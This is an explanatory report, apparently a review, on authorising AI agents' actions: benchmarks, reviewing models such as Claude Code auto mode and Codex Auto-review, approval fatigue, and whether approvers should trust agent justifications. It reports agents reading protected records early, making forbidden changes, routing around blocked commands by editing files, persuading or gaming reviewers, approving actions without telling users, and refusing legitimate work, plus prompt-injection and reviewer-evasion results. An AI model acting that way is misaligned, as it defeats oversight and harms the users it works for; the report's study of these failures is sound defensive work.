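Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations on 100 pairs in October and November 2026. The best passed 59.8% and the worst 10.3%. Four of them show how the failures differ:

| Model | Pairs passed | Unauthorized reads only | Other unauthorized actions | Authorized work completed | Authorized work refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
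| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% | 32.2% |

GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are effectively tied, but they fail in opposite ways. Neon never made a forbidden payment or other change, but it often opened protected records too early. It passed 94.8% of the pairs that didn't restrict reading and only 10.3% of those that did. Astra rarely opened records too early, but it refused nearly a third of the legitimate work.

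The ranking therefore depends on how seriously one takes unauthorized reads. If Zhao and Lin had ignored violations that involved only reading, Neon would have scored 92.7% and Astra 64.8%. They count these reads because nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential record. Counting them is a sound choice for a company that handles such records.

Across all 11 configurations, agents committed 1,115 violations in the unauthorized worlds. Premature reads made up 78.3% of these, and unverified changes or disclosures another 12.4%. The remaining 9.3% were wrong decisions by agents that had gathered enough evidence. Four in five premature reads came at the agent's first step. Some agents requested the policy and the protected record at the same time, which saved time but meant they learned the rule only after requesting the record. These shares depend on the choice of tasks. Reading was restricted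 in 42 of them, and a benchmark with fewer such tasks would produce fewer premature reads.

Missing evidence also explains most of the 1,204 failures to do legitimate work. In two-thirds of them, the agent never looked up the record that would have settled the question.

#### What a short checklist changed

To find out why agents read too early, Zhao and Lin wrote a separate set of 24 tasks and fixed it before running any model on it. Reading was restricted in 12 of them. For one condition, they added a checklist of about 60 words that named the relevant policy and the facts to confirm. It gave no answers and was identical in both worlds. Success on the 12 restricted tasks rose sharply:

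| Model | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |

On these tasks, the agents could find the facts and apply the rule when given a checklist. Their difficulty was recognising that they had to check before reading. But someone had to write a suitable checklist for each task, and Zhao and Lin didn't test a general instruction such as "check authorization first". The sample is also small. Across all 24 tasks, only Doubao-Seed's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

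The 59.8% figure also calls for caution because Zhao and Lin used models' results to choose the 100 pairs. At one stage they replaced five easier pairs with five that no model had passed, which lowered scores by one to five percentage points. The benchmark is useful for showing how agents fail, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail in an ordinary company.

In an access-request system, the agent would have to ask before opening the bank record. The approver would then need to know that the recipient had failed verification, which someone would have to look up.

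### When the reviewer already has the evidence

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, test a task closer to an approver's job. Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, gives a model a proposed operation, the policy and the evidence, and asks whether to allow the operation. For example, a refund is permitted while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. The benchmark has 50 scenarios, each with two sets of evidence under which the policy permits the operation and two under which it doesn't. Three security experts labelled the 200 cases and agreed unanimously on 186.

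Two of the eight configurations judged all 160 test cases correctly: Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model designed to apply written policies. Qwen3Guard, which screens only for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

The researchers also tested the models on 1,215 requests from public examples of two policy languages, OpenFGA and Cedar. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them. It approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and refused ten of the 767 permitted ones. The wrong approval let a user view a whole folder because he owned one document inside it. GPT-OSS Safeguard refused 174 permitted requests, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 forbidden ones. The policy engines supplied the right answers, so a company whose rules are already written in one of these languages can run the engine instead of a model. Models are more useful when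 the evidence is in emails, tickets or other prose.

The 99.1% isn't directly comparable with DeputyBench's 59.8%, because the tasks and models differ. But the four strongest configurations in DeputyBench also did well when they had gathered enough evidence before acting, avoiding a violation in 97% to 100% of unauthorized worlds. These runs may have been easier than average, but both results suggest that models judge authorization much better when they have the relevant facts. A harness could therefore fetch the verification result and attach it to the agent's request for the bank record.

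Jing and colleagues also found that a count of blocked actions can make a broken reviewer look safe. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, it often produced output that the software couldn't read, so the software blocked the operation. In one run, this reviewer allowed no forbidden operations but completed only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. After the researchers forced the model to use a valid output format, it completed 71 of the permitted operations and still allowed no forbidden ones.

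Adding a second reviewer can also block permitted requests. On the OpenFGA and Cedar requests, Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard to approve. This removed Qwen's only wrong approval, but it also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen had approved.

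## Do people or reviewing models make better approvers?

A reviewing model that sometimes approves a bad request may do better than a person who has stopped reading the approval prompts. The evidence favours models by a wide margin on plainly dangerous commands in long sessions. It is much less favourable to them when an action is wrong because of something the user knows but never wrote down. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell these agents.

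### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission prompts after answering many of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Anthropic suggests that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

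The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of careless reading than it seems, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewing model, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. People may also reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, not because it looks dangerous. The comparison does suggest that users read some requests closely enough to refuse them, but measuring how many dangerous commands they miss requires testing them with dangerous commands.

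Even attentive users can approve harmful actions, because many prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything its author wrote.

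Some users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and many other users have pre-approved broad groups of commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

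In auto mode, a reviewing model takes over most approvals from the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reported its launch on 24 March 2026, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describe the process:

1. Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or company has written. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary programs, such as one that allows every command beginning with `python`.
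2. Reading files and editing files in the working folder skip review. Changes to a few sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings, don't.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewing model, including most shell commands and web requests. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter allows the action, it runs. If not, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
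5. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. Approving the prompted action restarts auto mode.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages.

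Anthropic tells the model to interpret consent narrowly. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. Users can also set limits, such as "don't push until I review", and the model blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. The limit exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session.

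If the sales-report agent ran in auto mode and the job log was in its working folder, the agent could read the log without review. If it then tried to upload the customers' orders to an outside service, the command would go to the reviewing model, which blocks such transfers by default. Auto mode thus mainly controls what an agent does with data and puts few limits on which local files it reads, although a user can block reads outside the working folder.

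### How Codex's Auto-review decides

With Auto-review, Codex's requests to cross the sandbox boundary go to a second Codex agent instead of the user. This reviewer sees the exact request and a shortened transcript. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does so.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Most reads, and edits in the working folder | Anything the sandbox already allows |
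| Results of earlier tool calls | Hidden from the reviewer | Shown to the reviewer, shortened |
| Method | A fast filter, then a slower look at what it flags | A reviewing agent that can check facts |
| Repeated denials | Three in a row or 20 in total bring back manual prompts | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 end the turn |

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Of the 720 actions that needed approval in their illustrative snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

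Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests from inside OpenAI that users had already approved. This figure measures how often the model agrees with users who said yes, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

For safety, OpenAI used mostly artificial cases:

| Test | Correctly denied |
|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening security | 90.3% |
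| A planted instruction leads the agent to run hostile code or send data out | 99.3% |
| A hard set from MonitoringBench, where denying any one action in the sequence counts | 96.1% |

In the first row, which matters most for ordinary use, the model allowed about one bad action in ten. The prompt-injection score falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of those misses minor. OpenAI's own testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The company says Auto-review improves everyday safety but doesn't guarantee it. Auto-review also can't catch damage inside the sandbox.

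### The same dangerous commands, shown to people and to a model

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what appeared to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

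The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, from which the other two counts follow:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers therefore added very little as a second check, at least while they also had to answer all the other prompts.

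Human testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers a hypothesis that fits this decline, which is that developers review less closely as requests accumulate in a session. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving, failed to understand the commands or seen no reason to care.

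That last possibility is a serious limitation, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't harm their own code. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have had the opposite effect and made them more careful. The study can't separate the two effects. Anthropic was also testing its own product on commands it described as clearly dangerous. It didn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked commands in these sessions. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have beaten auto mode's 89%.

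These weaknesses probably don't reverse the result for this kind of command, because the gap between people and auto mode is so wide. But they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how a developer would protect a database she is responsible for.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some reserve manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's site, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production systems. If many users do this, serious harm would be more common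 in manual sessions even if both kinds of review were equally good.

#### An outside view, and planted instructions

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts tire people and that auto mode is the better option. But he notes that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. His main worry is prompt injection. For example, a software package could include instructions to fetch some files with a particular command before running its tests, and that command could install a hostile program that sends out all the data it can reach. An agent that follows the instructions appears to be doing what the user asked, and Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather restrict the data and tools the agent can reach.

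Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewing model | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is little evidence of auto mode's effect, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex result is better evidence that a reviewing model helps, since the attacks' success rate fell by more than two-thirds. But Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the two products.

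Some stronger attacks do get past auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the reviewing model missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the model, the miss rate fell to 7%. The tests included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the model, so the figure doesn't apply to normal use.

### People with fewer and clearer prompts

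An independent study found people much better at refusing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying airport lounge access or reading the user's private messages.

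One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and escalated ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants then approved 46% of those seven, so the group blocked only 53.9%. The model spared each participant eight prompts but did not improve the result. In a third group, participants set rules beforehand. They mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved so many of the seven that this group blocked the fewest.

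Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Among the people who received the model's escalations, 84% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, while only 30% let it post publicly that they were travelling. A user may add a phone call to a task, but Yan's measure counts either approval as a failure, so it probably overstates how often people chose badly.

Several differences might explain why Yan's participants refused much more often than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. The extra actions were also easier to understand than a shell command. Stakes alone can't explain the difference, because Yan's simulation had no real consequences either. The results suggest that better prompts could improve human review, but no one has tested both kinds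 of prompt on the same dangerous actions.

### Misses, false blocks and how rare danger is

The tester study covered only dangerous commands. When Anthropic released auto mode, it also published how often the system blocked safe ones:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
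| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from a very small set. If it represents nine misses out of 52, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

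In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the model's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

Because dangerous actions are rare, a low rate of false blocks can still produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an agent attempts 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. These counts are invented for illustration, and the error rates are Anthropic's from March 2026:

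dangerous actions caught = 100 × 0.83 = 83

dangerous actions allowed = 100 × 0.17 = 17

safe actions blocked = 99,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400

Auto mode would block about 483 actions, roughly five in six of them false alarms. If only ten of all the actions were dangerous, it would catch about eight and still block about 400 safe ones. A person who had to investigate every block could tire of them, as users tire of prompts. Auto mode mostly avoids this by reporting the block to the agent, which tries something else.

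With only its fast filter, auto mode would catch about 93 of the 100 dangerous actions but block nearly 8,500 safe ones. The slower second look prevents about 8,100 of those false blocks but lets through ten more dangerous actions. That may be worthwhile in a personal project with backups, but on a payment system, one of those ten actions could cost more than all the time saved is worth.

Anthropic similarly calls 17% a substantial improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The tester study suggests that few people review that carefully, at least when they face a long series of prompts.

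### Limits that the user never stated

Reviewing models do far worse when a request leaves its limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench soon after the mode launched. The benchmark has 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, in which the user's goal is clear but the request doesn't fully specify what the agent may touch.

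Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all changes were file edits in the project folder, which skip review. When an expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did examine, the reviewing model missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks.

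A November 2026 experiment used the same tasks to find out why reviewers fail. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* covers Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. The researchers recorded what each reviewer decided, then submitted the same actions again with and without a sentence stating the limits:

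| Reviewer | Bad actions approved at first | On repeat | On repeat, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Stating the limits also reduced the share of legitimate actions that the reviewers blocked, from 10–42% to 2% or 3%. Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the table isn't a ranking of the products.

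Of the 143 bad actions, 132 broke only limits that didn't appear in the request or in earlier tool results. A reviewer couldn't have known those limits, but it could have blocked the action until the user confirmed it. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. In a repeat test, Codex's usual reviewer approved 77 of 84 bad actions, and a more capable OpenAI model approved 82.

Codex's reviewer still made some errors when it could see the limits, because it rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them even though the user hadn't allowed them. Its explanations often mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

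Here the person who set the task has an advantage over any model, because she may know that half the files belong to a colleague and could refuse at once if the prompt names their owner. She might also approve without looking. Neither experiment included human approvers, so we can't compare people with models on the requests that models judge worst. Stating the limits at the start may matter more than who approves. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits included, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

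### The objection about control

Besides accuracy, control is a reason to want a person involved. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, argue that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't inspect or control. They reviewed 21 research systems that let users set permissions, and tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

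Their clearest example is the Claude chatbot, which lets users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved actions itself without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's technical log showed the action marked as needing no approval. Users couldn't turn this off without blocking the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, asked about every action covered by a permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Codex had a visible switch for Auto-review, but it applied to every tool in a session at once.

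The research systems don't yet offer a complete alternative. Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 systems: little work for the user, permissions with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None had all three. The products may also have changed since the test, and outsiders can't inspect how they work.

Options in Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review weaken the claim that users face only two choices. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code users can print the reviewing model's rules, edit them and list the services they trust. They can also write a rule that forces a prompt for a particular command, such as pushing code, while auto mode handles the rest. Ordinary software applies that rule before the command reaches the reviewing model, so the model can't override it. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's policy and lets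 users replace parts of it.

They address the complaint about transparency less well. The editable rules are prose, so a user can read every word and still not know how the model will apply them. When Claude Code blocks an action, most sessions show only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the model usually scores the action's severity without writing an explanation. The user has to guess whether the problem was the destination, the command or a lack of consent. Codex's reviewer does return a reason, but it may not reveal what determined the decision.

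Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed divide approvals between the model and a person. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks the reviews that Claude writes of colleagues' code. Anthropic selected these customers for publication, so their satisfaction proves little, but the arrangement makes sense because it leaves people with a few decisions about matters they understand. Anthropic also still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

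## Should the approver believe the reasons the agent gives?

An approver should treat an agent's reason as a claim to check, because the agent requesting access also wrote the reason. Designers disagree about how to use these reasons. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions. OpenAI lets its reviewer read some of its agent's explanations, and a Cisco proposal bases the whole decision on the agent's stated goal.

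### What a justification can do

A justification can give the approver information that isn't in the request. In the sales-report example, the owner of the exchange-rate table might wonder why an agent working on a sales report needs it. The agent can explain that the job stopped because that table arrived empty.

The stated reason also commits the agent to a purpose. If the agent said it needed the orders table to check whether last night's orders arrived, counting last night's rows fits that purpose, but listing every purchase since 2020 doesn't, even though the grant may allow both. The commitment only helps if someone compares the agent's queries with the stated purpose, and by then the agent may already have read the data.

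The justification also leaves a record, like the goals that Fleming and colleagues would log. An auditor who later finds a bad approval can see what the agent claimed.

An approver has to check an agent's reasons even when the agent is honest, because an honest agent can be wrong. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: an overeager agent, an honest mistake, planted instructions, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy will sincerely write that deleting it is harmless, and an overeager agent may sincerely believe that the user would want the deletion. Untrusted text can also shape both what an agent asks for and how it explains the request.

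### The case for hiding the agent's explanations

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewing model, including the short descriptions the agent attaches to its commands. It worries that the agent could write persuasive rationalizations, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier or that the agent owns the file it wants to delete. Anthropic also hides the results of tool calls, because hostile text usually enters through them.

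Anthropic tried two alternatives. When the reviewing model also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real actions that had exceeded what users wanted. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the review. When the model received only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

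These tests only weakly support Anthropic's choice. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and its published set of such actions has just 52 cases. It also added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so the drop in performance may have had little to do with the explanations.

The design also gives the reviewer less context. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and then tries to cancel job abc123. The lookup may have shown that abc123 was the user's only job, or it may have shown several jobs with unclear owners, and the agent picked the closest name. The reviewing model receives the same message and the same two commands in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that guessed in this way. Auto mode should block such a guess, but it may then also block an agent that did a careful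 lookup. Anthropic accepts this drawback because hiding command results protects the reviewer from instructions planted in them.

If a company reviewed read requests in the same way, the sales agent could have this problem too. The manager's message mentions only the sales report, so a reviewer that couldn't see the error in the log might reasonably refuse access to the exchange-rate table. The agent could then ask the manager to confirm that it should look there, which would put the missing context in a message the reviewer can read. But this would interrupt the manager, which automatic review was supposed to avoid.

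### The case for showing them

OpenAI gives Auto-review much more to read. Auto-review receives a transcript that typically includes the user's messages, the updates Codex has shown the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. The transcript excludes Codex's private reasoning. Auto-review also receives the exact request, which probably includes Codex's justification.

| What the reviewer can read | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex | Cisco's proposal |
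|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent's tool calls | Most of them | Relevant ones | No |
| Results of those calls | No | Relevant ones | No |
| The agent's own account | No | Updates shown to the user | The goal it submits |
| The agent's private reasoning | No | No | No |

A reviewer that saw the lookup result could confirm that abc123 belongs to the user and let the agent cancel it. But the agent's updates can also sway a reviewer that reads them. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for cases where Codex tries to game Auto-review, and they stop the agent after repeated denials partly to make such attempts less likely. They also warn that a model strategically hiding its intent could write a request that looks harmless.

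Auto-review explains its denials to Codex. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. An explanation that helps an agent choose a safer action could also help it make the denied action sound more acceptable. This is presumably one reason OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue a denied outcome by another route.

The Cisco proposal depends most on the agent's honesty. Its reviewing model receives no message from the user, so if the agent misdescribes the task, the model has nothing to compare the description with. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could word its task to obtain excessive permissions, and they leave defences to future work. Attaching the user's original prompt, as another Cisco team's task matcher does, would give the model an account of the task that the agent didn't write.

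#### How easily arguments move a model

The earlier study of phone permissions found that some models granted clearly unnecessary access when the justification sounded plausible. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect when models decided hard legal questions from real cases. The quality of the arguments sometimes affected even the larger models very strongly.

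Being persuadable isn't necessarily a fault, since a judge who never responded to arguments would be a bad judge. The paper doesn't propose a correct level of persuadability or assess whether the models' decisions were right. But persuadability is a bigger risk in an approver than in a judge, because a court hears both sides, while an access request usually comes with only an argument for approval.

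Detail can also persuade. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. They could read the whole paper and written reviews that disagreed about it. When two reviews cited specific passages and two were generic, the models tended to follow the specific ones, whichever side those reviews took.

An agent can easily add details to a justification. These details are useful when the approver can check them, because a false one can expose a bad request. Otherwise, they may just make the request more convincing.

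### Evidence is different from authority

A reason can be true and relevant without entitling the agent to anything. Evidence helps the approver establish a fact, while authority is the right to permit something. In Zhou and Zhang's partner-company example, the user had already permitted a choice, and the directory that identified Alice supplied evidence for making it. The document containing a request to send Bob a copy had no authority to add him.

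That document may still be genuine, and it may even contain facts that belong in the report. A system therefore needs to record which decisions each source is allowed to influence, in addition to labeling sources as trusted or untrusted.

The sales report involves several sources with different roles:

| Source | What the approver can learn or obtain from it | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
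| The manager's message | The task | Access to data that another team owns |
| The job log | That the exchange-rate table arrived empty | Whether the agent may read that table |
| The company directory | Who owns the table | Whether the owner agrees |
| The table's owner | Permission to read it | Whether the log is accurate |
| The agent's justification | Where to look for evidence | Whether its own claims are true |

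Agents can confuse statements of fact with approvals when they summarise. Suppose a finance officer writes, "The figures are correct, and you can send them to Alice until Friday." An agent might later report that finance has approved the figures for release. That report still conveys that the figures are correct, but it omits that the approval covered only Alice and ended on Friday.

Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to its original source and recording which decisions that source may influence. A system could then check that the officer said this and had the right to approve it. They note that the links are hard to maintain when an agent combines several sources in one sentence.

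Xie and colleagues measured a similar loss using 120 inquiries by UK parliamentary committees. For each inquiry, they took one claim from each of two witnesses and added two limitations to each claim, such as a small sample or a restricted period. Models then read the evidence and wrote the committees' reports. Depending on the model, 20% to 65% of the claims they cited appeared without either limitation. Telling the models to represent the evidence properly reduced these omissions but didn't eliminate them. The test didn't involve access requests, but an approval that lost its recipient and end date in the same way would permit far more than the officer intended.

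When a Claude Code agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction appears in the subagent's transcript where the user's message would normally be. A reviewing model that saw only this transcript would treat the instruction as the user's, even if the work was the agent's own idea. Anthropic therefore also has the reviewing model check the instruction at the moment of delegation, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

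When a user overrides a denial in OpenAI's Codex, the software adds a marker for that exact action to the reviewer's context, so the reviewer doesn't have to take the agent's word that the user agreed.

### How to check a reason

A justification usually contains several claims, and the approver can check them against different records. The sales agent's request included four:

| Claim | Where to check it |
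|---|---|
| The manager asked why the report failed | The manager's original message |
| Last night's run stopped partway | The job scheduler |
| The job builds the report from the orders table | The job's configuration |
| The log should contain the error | Only the log itself |

The last claim is a prediction, so the approver can only judge whether it is plausible and how much access is needed to test it. Reading one log is a small risk. The approver must also check that the requested access follows from the claims, because all four could be true and still not explain a request for the salary table.

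The check is only independent if the agent couldn't have written the record. If the agent can edit the job's configuration, the approver should look at a version from before the task began. Meta infers intentions from recent activity, and the same caution applies to that activity if the requester is an agent.

Models seem fairly good at rejecting a false statement when the correct record is available. Xie and colleagues gave models the materials from 120 US Supreme Court cases and asked them to write the rulings. The researchers changed a procedural fact in one side's arguments, most often what the lower court had decided, but left the official record in the same folder correct. The models repeated the false fact in only 2.9% of their rulings.

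They didn't necessarily detect the other 97% of the errors, since a ruling that never mentioned the fact also counted as avoiding the error. The models also had a short, reliable record to consult. A company's approver might need to find the right record first, and many claims in access requests have no official record.

Being able to check the agent's reasons doesn't guarantee a sound decision either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judge models that can investigate for themselves whether another agent has completed a task. An offhand remark that the agent might have failed changed roughly one in ten of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the speaker admitted to having only skimmed the work. A judge with tools can therefore still give weight to a worthless opinion, but the result doesn't show how often a similar remark in the agent's favor would win an approval.

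A compromise between Anthropic's design and OpenAI's would use the agent's reason only to find evidence. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent would name the lookup that identified abc123. The harness would repeat the lookup and give the reviewer the job's number and owner along with the user's message, but not the agent's argument or the rest of the output. The reviewer could then approve the careful agent and stop the one that guessed. Anthropic's published comparison doesn't include this arrangement. It would work only where the relevant fact is in a structured record, because a free-text field could expose the reviewer to hostile instructions again.

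### What happens when people state their reasons

Computer scientists worked on stated reasons long before AI agents existed. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, proposed that a database should record the purposes for which people may use each piece of data. The purposes form a tree, with general ones such as "marketing" above specific ones such as "direct marketing". A person who wants the data states a purpose, and the system allows access only if

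AP ∈ AIP↓ and AP ∉ PIP↕

AP is the stated purpose. The set AIP↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. The set PIP↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

Suppose a company allows any use of its customer data except marketing by third parties. An employee who gives "administration" as the purpose gets access, but one who gives "marketing" is refused because that includes the prohibited use. To get access, the second employee would have to state a narrower purpose that excludes it, such as "direct marketing". An approver could reasonably require the same of agents.

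The system must also decide whether to accept the stated purpose. Byun and colleagues check whether the person's role permits that purpose. Administrators can add conditions. For example, they can allow only members of the e-marketing team who handle service updates to claim that purpose, and perhaps only during business hours.

This stops people from claiming purposes that don't belong to their jobs, but it can't establish why someone opened a particular record. An employee who handles service updates could state that purpose and look up a neighbour. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, a journal article on the same approach, Byun and Li acknowledge that determining or verifying a purpose is "not trivial".

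When an agent requests access, the harness can take the purpose from the user's instruction, so the agent doesn't choose it. The approver then only has to judge whether the requested data serves that purpose. This is an advantage over requests from humans, although a smaller one when the instruction is vague, such as "find out why last night's report failed".

#### Emergency access in hospitals

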